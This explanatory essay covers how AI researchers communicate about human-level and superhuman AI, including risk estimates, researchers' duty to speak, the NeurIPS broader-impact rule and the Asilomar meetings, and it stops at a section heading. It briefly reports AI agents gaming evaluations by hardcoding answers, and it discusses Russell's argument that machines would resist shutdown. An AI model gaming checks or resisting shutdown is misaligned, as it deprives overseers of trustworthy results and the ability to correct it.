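# How AI researchers communicate about human-level and superhuman AI and prepare for it

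## What human-level and superhuman AI mean, and who speaks about them

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly every mental task at least as well as a person. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, would far exceed the best people at nearly all mental work. Researchers have talked about both in public since the early 1950s, first on the radio and in journals, later in open letters, surveys, government reports and resignation statements. Some meant to warn, some meant to reassure, and others have tried to work out what governments, companies and workers should do before such machines arrive.

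The earliest warnings came from mathematicians who knew the first computers well. In May 1951 Alan Turing told BBC listeners, in the talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, that machines might come to think better than people, and that even if people could still cut the power, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He expected this within a thousand years, if it happened at all. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, estimates that such broadcasts usually drew around 90,000 listeners and notes that the other speakers in the series repeatedly reassured listeners about "electronic brains". Norbert Wiener had come to see speaking out as a duty and had chosen "a position of the greatest publicity" (his autobiography, as quoted by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017)). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960)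 warned that anyone who starts a fast machine that nobody can interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Such a machine would design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion", and people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers usually drop that condition. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction".

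### The basic terms

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts this history and finds that researchers still have no clear way to measure how close they are to AGI.

People define human-level AI in very different ways. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collect the main definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study. Under OpenAI's founding charter, the AI must be able to do most economically valuable work. A definition common in surveys requires it to do the work of most professions as well as a typical human. Some forecasters require it to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning a new job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future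 of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers when it came out, asked about machines that do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which, taken literally, includes physical work such as plumbing. An AI that keeps a company's accounts, drafts its contracts, and picks up a third office job about as fast as a good new hire might well meet OpenAI's definition and still be years away from meeting the survey's.

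*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches the "versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this with the kinds of mental tests that psychologists give people. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

Two papers object to using humans as the standard for AI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ so much in schooling, culture and tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human thinking is not general, so it makes a poor model of generality. These objections seem right as criticism of a theoretical concept. They matter less for public discussion, where people mostly want to know whether a machine could do the work that society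 now relies on people to do. That question has an answer even if its boundaries are vague. The objections do show that a date for "AGI" is not very informative until the speaker says whose definition it uses. When Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about all tasks and others about all occupations, the two forecasts were about seventy years apart.

Machines have long outperformed people at single tasks. Calculators do so at arithmetic, and the program AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Wiener already described checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Superhuman AI would have a lead like AlphaGo's in chemistry, law, persuasion and military planning all at once. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has called the idea meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. The computer scientist Stuart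 Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people. By Kelly's argument, nobody could then call people smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In Wiener's example of a failure, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, the factory obeys, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy. Grace and colleagues gave their respondents Russell's summary of the problem: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written after the release of GPT-4, Yoshua Bengio argues that understanding an intention is separate from acting on it, so a machine clever enough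 to understand what the owner really meant might still not do it. Companies, for example, regularly exploit loopholes in laws even though they understand what the laws are for.

In recursive self-improvement, the modern version of Good's intelligence explosion, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. Sarma and colleagues reserve the term for systems that automate all or nearly all of that research, but milder forms already exist. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". In that case AI helped its developers, and people still ran the process. It is hard to tell when AI has gone from helping with the research to taking it over. As one threshold, Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems come to do more than half of AI research, planners who had assumed a slow approach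 to AGI should revise their assumptions.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction. Survey questions often cover more than that. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which could include a future where everyone lives comfortably but machines permanently make every important decision. Bengio's term "catastrophic" is broader still and includes severe harm to democracy and human rights.

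Where would a number for such a risk come from? Bengio breaks the question into four probabilities:

- $P_A$: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- $P_B$: given that, someone will deliberately set it a catastrophic task.
- $P_C$: given the same, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
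- $P_D$: if either happens, existing defenses will protect people anyway.

The risk is then roughly

$$P_A \times [1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)] \times (1-P_D).$$

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two bad instructions occurs, if the two are independent. If the first three probabilities are 50 percent and the last is 80 percent, values chosen only for illustration, the risk is 7.5 percent. If the last is 50 percent instead, the risk is almost 19 percent. So two people can agree about the technology and still reach very different risk estimates because they disagree about how well police forces, hospitals and network defenders would cope. Bengio likewise says that filling in the values takes expertise in several fields, not just AI.

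### What AI can do in December 2026

These questions felt remote for most of the time researchers have been asking them. By the fall of 2023, the dates researchers predicted for some kinds of skilled work were only a few years away. Those surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch on its own by 2028.

AI has improved quickly at programming since then. In December 2025, the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A year later, the strongest public models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Human-level AI has not arrived under the survey's definition, which includes physical work such as plumbing, but it is much closer under a definition that covers only work done at a computer.

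### Who speaks

Academic researchers know the methods and can publish what they like, but they rarely see a model before its release. They also gain readers, grants and standing when their views get attention. Russell's 2019 article, for instance, was based on a chapter of his book, which came out the same month. Such incentives are a reason to check an argument, but they don't affect whether it is sound.

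Researchers at frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have information that outsiders lack. Sarma and colleagues think these companies are best placed to track how much AI is speeding up AI research, but expect them to hesitate to share the figures for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. Company researchers also have a financial stake in their employer, through their salaries and often shares. Russell suspected that the reassurances he kept hearing from AI researchers, inside and outside companies, came less from money than from tribalism, an urge to defend the field against what feels like an attack. One of his examples is Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, who argued that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that a machine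 with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody built one in, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Knowing who employs LeCun doesn't settle this dispute, which depends on how goal-directed the machines are.

Executives know the budgets, the plans and the internal results, and they talk to investors, customers and regulators at the same time. They can benefit both from saying that human-level AI is close, which helps to raise money, and from saying that the risks are overblown, which helps to keep regulators away. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, played down the risks when he said that people arguing against AI were arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Other company leaders put AGI one to four years away, according to Sarma and colleagues. They take such forecasts seriously but want forecasting institutions to be independent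 of the organizations whose futures they predict.

Campaigners tend to know more than the other groups about legislators and audiences, and usually less about the technology, for which they rely on sympathetic experts. They need attention, donations and eventually laws, and alarming messages bring in all three more readily than dismissive ones. The groups overlap. Russell, for example, is a professor who also campaigns against autonomous weapons and initiated the widely viewed film *Slaughterbots*. No group can claim expertise in predicting the future. Grace and colleagues say that their 2,778 respondents are experts in AI but are not known to be unusually skilled at forecasting.

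### What the speakers want

A speaker may want to inform people, to warn them, to win their support for a policy, or to consult them.

Informing means leaving the audience with a more accurate picture. The physicist Douglas Hartree did this in the first of the 1951 talks by describing the five parts of a computer. Informing presupposes that the public's picture is inaccurate, and researchers tend to think it is. Wiener complained of the public's "imperfect understanding" of machines. In the 2023 survey, about 55 percent of those asked said people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

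A warning is meant to draw people's attention to a danger they would otherwise neglect, and it can work without teaching them much. Russell compares AI to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. No one would wait until 2068 to start on a defense, because nobody can say in advance how long it will take. Campaigning for a policy goes further by proposing a specific response to the danger. In a consultation, the speaker asks the public questions, and the exercise is a sham unless the answers can change what somebody does.

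Bengio's FAQ attempts all of these on a single page. He explains how current systems work, warns that superhuman ones may be near, argues for licensing and audits, and invites readers to estimate the four probabilities themselves. Combining these aims is reasonable, but it makes success hard to define. A test of readers' knowledge would show whether he informed them, and a new licensing law might show that he persuaded someone. The aims can also conflict. An exaggerated warning may move people to act but leave them worse informed, while a careful account of the uncertainty may leave them unconcerned when the speaker thinks they should be contacting their representatives.

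### Why effects are hard to measure

When public concern rises in the month after an open letter, usually nobody can say whether the letter caused it, because too much else happened in the same month. Grace and colleagues list events from the year or so before their 2023 survey: the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Bing's chatbot and two versions of Claude, two widely publicized letters on AI safety, and the first moves toward regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI were 13 years earlier in that survey than in the 2022 one. The letters may have contributed to the change, or the forecasts may have changed because the researchers had tried the chatbots.

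The crowding has since got worse. Sarma and colleagues count four frontier companies releasing major models within 25 days in late 2025, and on February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. A speech, a news cycle and a new model now routinely come in the same week. The causes also affect each other, since a striking model prompts both the warning and the coverage, and leads journalists to give the warning more space.

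Poll results also depend on how the questions are worded, which researchers call a framing effect. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. A rise of a few points between two polls with different wording is therefore almost no evidence that opinions have changed.

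An experiment can get around some of this. If researchers show a warning to a random half of a group and something neutral to the other half, news and model launches affect both halves alike, and any difference between them comes from the warning. But the setting is artificial, and a paid participant reading a paragraph on a screen is in a very different position from a voter or a minister. Outside the laboratory, the best evidence is often someone's own account of why they changed their mind, though people are not always right about their reasons. Bengio used to think that superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away and later changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years. He attributes the change to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and doesn't mention anyone's warning.

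## Whether researchers have a duty to speak, and the conference rule that tested the idea

Wiener thought he was obliged to speak in public about what machines might do. Many scientists after him took the opposite view. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), by Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, reports the philosopher Heather Douglas's finding that since the 1960s scientific thinking has leaned toward a "value-free ideal", which limits how far scientists let social, ethical or political values into their work. On a strict reading, someone who builds a better image classifier has a duty only to write a correct paper about image classifiers. People have long argued about whether AI researchers owe more than that, and in 2020 one of the field's main conferences introduced a rule on the question.

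### Four arguments for a duty

The simplest argument for a duty to speak is that anyone who knows of a serious danger to others, and can warn them with little effort when few other people could, ought to do so. AI researchers know things about AI that almost nobody else knows, so they ought to speak when they see a danger in it. An AI researcher makes a milder version of this case in *In Favor of More Science Communication by AI Researchers*, an undated essay in Last Week in AI. The essay describes a media craze about Facebook chatbots that had supposedly invented a secret language. The story began with one innocuous sentence in a research paper, was picked up in a tweet and then an article, and spread without encouragement from the researchers or the company. Researchers could not have stopped it by avoiding exaggeration in their own papers, so somebody who understood the work had to correct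 the story publicly.

But being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do to a society. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticize the survey by Grace and colleagues for treating AI researchers as people with "privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. This objection seems right, but it mostly limits what researchers should talk about. A machine-learning researcher can contribute a good deal to Bengio's calculation of catastrophic risk on how soon superhuman AI might be cheap, but not much on whether hospitals would cope with an attack. Someone who knows only about the first should still share what they know and be clear about what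 they don't.

Another argument starts from the premise that people who help create a risk owe more to those exposed to it than bystanders do. AI researchers help create whatever risks AI brings, so they owe the public at least a warning, even where a bystander with the same knowledge could acceptably stay silent. Many researchers accept something like the first premise. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts.

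The people who contribute most also have the most to gain or lose. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train models on copyrighted material without the owners' consent. Most practitioners were opposed, but 31 percent were in favor, compared with 4 percent of the public. Loakman and Lin raise a possible conflict of interest, since faster development can mean better pay and promotion for practitioners. Their sample was small and came largely through mailing lists and social media, and some evidence suggests that money may not be the whole explanation. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked a similar question, 43 percent of researchers in industry wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators, close to the 47 percent among academics. But researchers in companies agreed more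 often than others that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

A conflict of interest is a good reason for researchers to disclose their employer and shares, but a poor reason to stay silent, because silence keeps information from the audience. People who know about the shares can give less weight to a researcher's reassurances, and also to warnings, since some critics treat company warnings as marketing.

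The argument from consent is that it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their agreement, and they can't agree to a risk that no one has described to them, so those who understand the risk have to describe it. One objection is that knowing about a risk doesn't give people the power to refuse it. A nurse in Leeds who learns that a company in California is about to train a dangerous model has no way to withhold her consent. If consent matters here, it has to come through governments, so researchers owe an account of the risk to legislators and regulators as much as to newspaper readers. Someone also has to ask people whether they agree once they have been informed.

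Researchers have a duty to be candid even if they reject the other three arguments. The public relies on experts, and an expert who leaves out what worries them most misleads it. So researchers who speak publicly at all should not say less than they do in private. If a researcher tells colleagues that the extinction risk is 10 percent but tells a reporter only that AI "raises some challenges", the statement to the reporter is true but misleading. A researcher who privately thinks the danger is remote but plays it up in grant applications also fails in this duty.

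One concern is that candour would turn every worried researcher into a campaigner. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. gave the classic statement of this concern in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. He distinguishes an issue advocate, who uses expertise to win support for one policy, from an honest broker, who sets out the available policies and their probable effects and leaves the choice to others. On AI, an advocate might press for licensing, while a broker would lay out licensing, voluntary testing, a ban and doing nothing. The fear is that people will stop trusting experts on the facts once those experts become advocates.

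British polls give this fear some support. Times Higher Education reported one under the headline *Science too driven by political causes, third of UK voters fear*. In the article, Mark Henderson of Wellcome, a research charity, says that scientists' prevailing views and values don't represent those of the wider public. When Ipsos asked people in the UK in 2025 whether scientists know best what is good for us, 21 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Neither poll was about AI, and neither shows that campaigning lowers trust. They show only that many people already doubted scientists' judgment on matters beyond the science.

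Pielke's distinction can be reconciled with candour. He accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to hidden advocacy, in which a scientist presents a policy preference as if it followed from the science. A researcher can candidly say that the risk is about 10 percent, explain why, and leave the policy choice open by adding that people who share this estimate disagree about licensing. The four arguments support a duty for researchers to tell the public about dangers they understand from their own work, and to disclose their real level of confidence and their financial stake, but none supports a duty to campaign.

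### The NeurIPS rule

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the top venues for machine-learning research, and careers depend on publishing there. For the 2020 meeting, its organizers required every paper to include a statement of its "potential broader impact", covering ethical aspects and "future societal consequences", both good and bad. The computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues had earlier proposed that peer review should consider such consequences. The statement didn't count toward the page limit, and researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. Reviewers could also refer a worrying paper to a panel of ethics experts.

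The organizers were less clear about what would happen to a bad statement. In their FAQ, they promised that no paper would "be rejected solely on the basis of" its statement, but in the call for papers they warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues think this conflict invited confusion.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, about seven sentences. In 10 percent of the papers the authors effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". Opting out was most common in theory papers, at 25 percent, and least common in papers on the social aspects of machine learning, at 1 percent. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, while words for strengths were about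 twice as common as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues call this word count a crude measure, and it probably understates how positive the statements were, because an author who mentions a use in healthcare usually means it as a benefit without saying "positive".

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Some authors denied any downside ("no one is put at disadvantage from this research"). Others argued that their method only improved on existing ones, so it gave bad actors nothing new. That argument is fair for almost any single paper, but when many researchers make it, a field can produce a large change for which no one feels responsible. Authors also commonly described benefits at length and then added one sentence about possible harm near the end, for example that any reinforcement learning method might find military uses.

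The statements also covered a narrow range of subjects. Efficiency came up in 30 percent of the 300 statements, bias in 24 percent, privacy in 19 percent and effects on labor in 6 percent. Nanayakkara and colleagues counted eleven kinds of impact, and loss of human control over AI was not among them, though a few authors may have mentioned it. Readers in 2020 could therefore learn almost nothing from these statements about what machine-learning researchers thought about superhuman AI.

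The longest statement came with the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It ran to 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The paper's author list included people whose main contribution was this analysis. But most of the 50 researchers surveyed by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault had spent less than two hours on their statements, and just under half had spent less than one. Sixteen percent had asked someone outside for help, and some who supported the rule said that thinking the matter through was the most valuable part.

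Ashurst and colleagues blame the incentives. Authors had to write something, but nobody required it to be good, and a frank paragraph about harms could only hurt them. They also found that about a third of the papers had authors from both universities and companies, so any pressure from companies probably reaches many academics too. They are cautious about judging the idea from a single year with little guidance, which seems fair. Still, the results mostly don't fit the arguments for a duty. If researchers had special knowledge of the dangers and only lacked an occasion to share it, we would expect them to write more than seven sentences when given unlimited extra pages.

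The rule lasted one year. After reviewing a survey of authors and discussions at a workshop, the 2021 chairs reported that authors wanted both "more guidance" on responsible research and "more flexibility" in how they discussed it. They replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors answered, among other questions, whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. Such a discussion now counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised by one page that authors could use for anything. The general idea still spread. According to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), a paper on AI ethics, the computer vision conference CVPR adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work.

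A recent paper illustrates how authors respond to the checklist. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents twelve hours and eight high-end processors to improve published machine-learning models in fields such as chemistry and genomics. On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one agent beat the best published result. In a pilot study, before the researchers tightened the rules, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for instance by hardcoding the answers. The work is directly relevant to recursive self-improvement, since improving machine-learning models is a large part of what AI researchers do.

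Under "Broader impacts", Zhong and colleagues answered "Yes" and explained in one sentence that the paper covers beneficial uses and that an appendix discusses potential misuse "at a high level". The main risk the appendix names is that stronger automated methods could be transferred to "less benign domains". Under "Safeguards", they answered that the question didn't apply because their data and code "do not present risk for misuse". The two answers are compatible, since the safeguards question concerns only what they release. One paper can't represent thousands, and this one says more about risk than many of the 2020 statements did.

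Under the printed guidelines, which matter more than this one answer, authors should point out harms when there is "a direct path" from the research to a harmful use. They don't need to point out that a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks could help people train deepfake generators faster. This is sensible for most papers, because otherwise every author would copy out the same warning. But it also excuses authors from discussing general-purpose progress, which is the source of the worry about superhuman AI. Many small, generic improvements could add up to a dangerous system without any single paper having a direct path to harm.

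### What researchers say they owe the public

Outside the conference, researchers seem willing to accept responsibility but less willing to share decisions. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 replies. The response rate was 7.6 percent, and 77 percent of those who answered worked at universities or research organizations. Two thirds accepted responsibility for impacts, but this may well be an overestimate, because people who answer a survey about responsibility probably care about it more than those who don't.

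*Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, finds that respondents tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, in which people distrust a technology because they don't understand it and more explanation would fix that. They want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which roughly means in questions about how people use AI rather than what researchers build. They also think it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

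When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for their single biggest worry about AI, 5.4 percent gave answers about other people misunderstanding it. Only 0.1 percent, a handful of people, named the lack of public involvement in governing it. Respondents could give only one worry, so this doesn't show that the rest were indifferent. But the answers are consistent with researchers thinking of engagement mainly as teaching. Teaching would satisfy the argument from special knowledge, but the argument from consent requires that the public be able to answer back. According to the essay in Last Week in AI, only "a small minority" of AI researchers do any teaching of this kind, though it gives no figure.

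Mathematicians have gone further on paper. About 60 people from 10 countries met at Leiden University in September 2025 to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. A working group convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The declaration says that mathematicians ought to help serious science journalists and join public debate, so that people can make sense of results obtained with AI. It considers this most important within a mathematician's own subfield, where it takes a specialist to judge whether a result is deep or merely difficult. This is a good answer to the objection about expertise, because it ties the duty to what a person knows.

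The drafters also want mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work". They ask companies to respect the freedom of employees and contributors to speak openly about corporate policies, though that freedom depends partly on employment contracts and the law. They also call for more regulation of the AI industry, which makes them open advocates as well as explainers in Pielke's terms. The Leiden drafters ask for much more than the little NeurIPS asked of its authors, but they can only invite people to sign, whereas NeurIPS could refuse a paper.

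### The duty not to overstate

A duty to speak would do harm if researchers met it by exaggerating. The Leiden drafters advise policymakers "Don't believe the hype", arguing that technology companies profit from overstating what their products can do. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 7 percent of company researchers also named hype as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of the others.

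Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, worried about this well before chatbots became popular. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017), he imagines an AI researcher on a plane whose neighbor asks what is behind the recent progress. If the researcher says computers have become good at fitting complicated functions to very large amounts of data, the neighbor is impressed and satisfied. But if the researcher claims that the field has found "a new theory of the mind", the neighbor starts to worry about Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. Darwiche held that such careless descriptions misinform the public, and that public fear of superintelligence could "only be attributed to" them.

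Darwiche explained carefully how the systems worked, but the reassurance he drew from that has aged badly. He wrote that recent progress was "nothing close to a breakthrough that justifies worrying about doomsday scenarios", and asked, plainly expecting the answer no, whether deep learning could pass a science test at the level of a competent middle schooler. Nine years later, the agents in the study by Zhong and colleagues were improving on specialists' published models in 11 scientific domains. Darwiche's colleague Mike Wellman offers a better guide in one of Darwiche's own footnotes, where he remarks that the surprising success of deep learning should remind everyone that advances can come suddenly, and that "we should be prepared". A researcher who presents a correct description of today's systems as a forecast can overstate the case for calm, just as others overstate the case for alarm.

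Vocabulary can mislead even when every sentence is defensible. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coin "glosslighting" for a habit they find throughout the field. A speaker gives an everyday word a narrow technical meaning, benefits from its everyday associations, and retreats to the technical meaning when somebody objects. Their examples include "hallucination" for a false output and "reasoning" for the text a model generates before its answer. The researchers who popularized the second usage said they were leaving open whether the network was really reasoning, yet they claimed in their paper's title that their method "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues add that this can happen without any intent to deceive.

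That last point makes the charge hard to answer, since nearly every science borrows everyday words. The plainer language that LaCroix and colleagues prefer can also mislead. Someone who hears only that a model produces statistically likely text would be unlikely to guess that it can work on a scientific problem for twelve hours and beat the published result. Still, the criticism is strong for words that policy depends on, and "alignment" is the clearest case. *Public engagement with AI* (2025), a post on the blog Making Science Public, observes that lay people take the word to mean that AI is good or safe in some general way. Researchers often mean a specific technical problem such as reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task. As LaCroix and colleagues point out, developers often work with narrow stand-ins such as people's preferences between answers.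 So a company might truthfully announce that its new model is "better aligned", meaning that raters liked its answers more, and a minister might reasonably conclude that it is safer to put in charge of something. The minister would be less likely to misread the announcement if it said that raters preferred the new model's answers.

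## Expert meetings and agreed principles, 2009 to 2017

Before NeurIPS asked authors to consider consequences individually, senior researchers had tried to do so together at a small meeting in 2009 and two larger ones in 2015 and 2017. The meetings produced an interim report, an open letter and a list of 23 principles. Several attendees now run companies that compete to build superhuman AI.

### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

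Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research convened the panel while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, all researchers. They talked by email and phone for several months, in subgroups on long-term fears, near-term problems, and law and ethics. In February 2009 they met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. The location was partly symbolic, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

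In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Horvitz and Selman described the panel as skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but they didn't mention a vote. The subgroup on long-term fears suggested telling outsiders about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The panel also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems will behave. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, saw little of the urgency that biologists had felt in 1975. The biologists' field was moving fast, and they had paused experiments until they understood the hazards better, whereas AI researchers were if anything disappointed by how slowly theirs was moving.

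The panel was "skeptical overall", but its members held a wide range of views. According to Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), David McAllester, who led the group on long-term control, thought machines would inevitably design smarter versions of themselves and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". The interim report gave no indication that a panelist held this view.

Six panel members presented highlights at IJCAI (2009), a large AI conference, a month before the panel's first publication, an interim report. The main follow-up was another study, AI100, which Horvitz persuaded Stanford to host in 2014. It is meant to report on AI every five years for a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) wanted it to examine how people might lose control of AI, how to prevent that, and whether anxiety about losing control could "lead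 to a slow down or shutdown of important AI research". He argued that delays in bringing useful AI into hospitals were already causing deaths, and that such delays would probably continue to matter more than fears of losing control.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the January 2015 Puerto Rico meeting, Selman recalled that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside the field and that the panel had found them alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Few had predicted this, and many had given up on neural networks, the method behind it.

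The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, hosted the conference. Its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz, Selman, Russell and all three founders of DeepMind among the organizers. The organizers admitted no media, and nobody could share a talk without the speaker's permission. The program began with law and economics and reached "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" only late on the second day of talks. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had set out the case for worrying about superhuman AI, spoke in that session, as did Elon Musk. McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, found it remarkable that someone as famous as Musk had come to an AI ethics conference.

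Most of the AI researchers there guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to an institute text that Pressenza reposted. People who accept an invitation to a weekend like this probably take the prospect more seriously than those who don't, so their guesses are weak evidence of what the field as a whole expects.

Researchers expressed their agreement by signing an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a list of suitable topics attached. The letter mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence. It eventually drew more than 11,000 signatures, including those of two prominent skeptics, LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers agreed much less about what to do next. Selman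 pointed out that the biologists could deal with much of their risk by physically containing experiments. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but they could hardly restrict face recognition, which already existed. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems themselves.

Within two weeks of the letter, Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research and pointed to the letter's signatories: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015)). Almost 300 teams applied, and by July the institute had awarded $7 million to 37 projects, as Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reported. Some winners planned to teach AI systems what people want, and others to make systems explain their decisions. Open Philanthropy, a funder of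 AI safety work, recommended a further $1.2 million for the program. Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018) describes a second round, which paid for ten more grants.

### Asilomar, 2017

Two years later the institute invited about 150 people to Asilomar. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists among the guests Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Musk, and the Google co-founder Larry Page. LeCun, Etzioni and Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, also came. The organizers posted talks only with the speaker's approval, under a confidentiality promise nicknamed the "FrieNDA", but they expected to post almost all of them.

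The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the principles were developed. Before the meeting, the organizers collected proposals from existing reports, condensed them into a list, surveyed the guests and revised the list. Small groups at the meeting then rewrote the principles, sometimes leaving several competing versions of one. Everyone said which versions they supported, and the organizers kept only those backed by at least 90 percent, so if all 150 or so attendees answered, about sixteen could block a principle.

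A threshold like that favors wording that is hard to object to, as some guests noticed. The principle on risks calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Dan Weld of the University of Washington endorsed it, asking "How could I disagree?", but disliked the hint that AI was likely to threaten human existence. Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, also interviewed the philosopher Patrick Lin, who asked what "commensurate" meant when a catastrophe had a 0.000001 percent chance of happening. If it would kill eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 deaths, which justifies a modest effort. But if the people who would otherwise live in later centuries also count, the same chance could justify almost any expense. Nate Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that attention should go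 where it does the most good, which may not be the largest risk. He offered a stricter version with the explicit claim that mishandling human-level machines "poses enormous global accident risks". That version would have been much more informative, but it might well have fallen short of 90 percent.

### Persuading colleagues before the public

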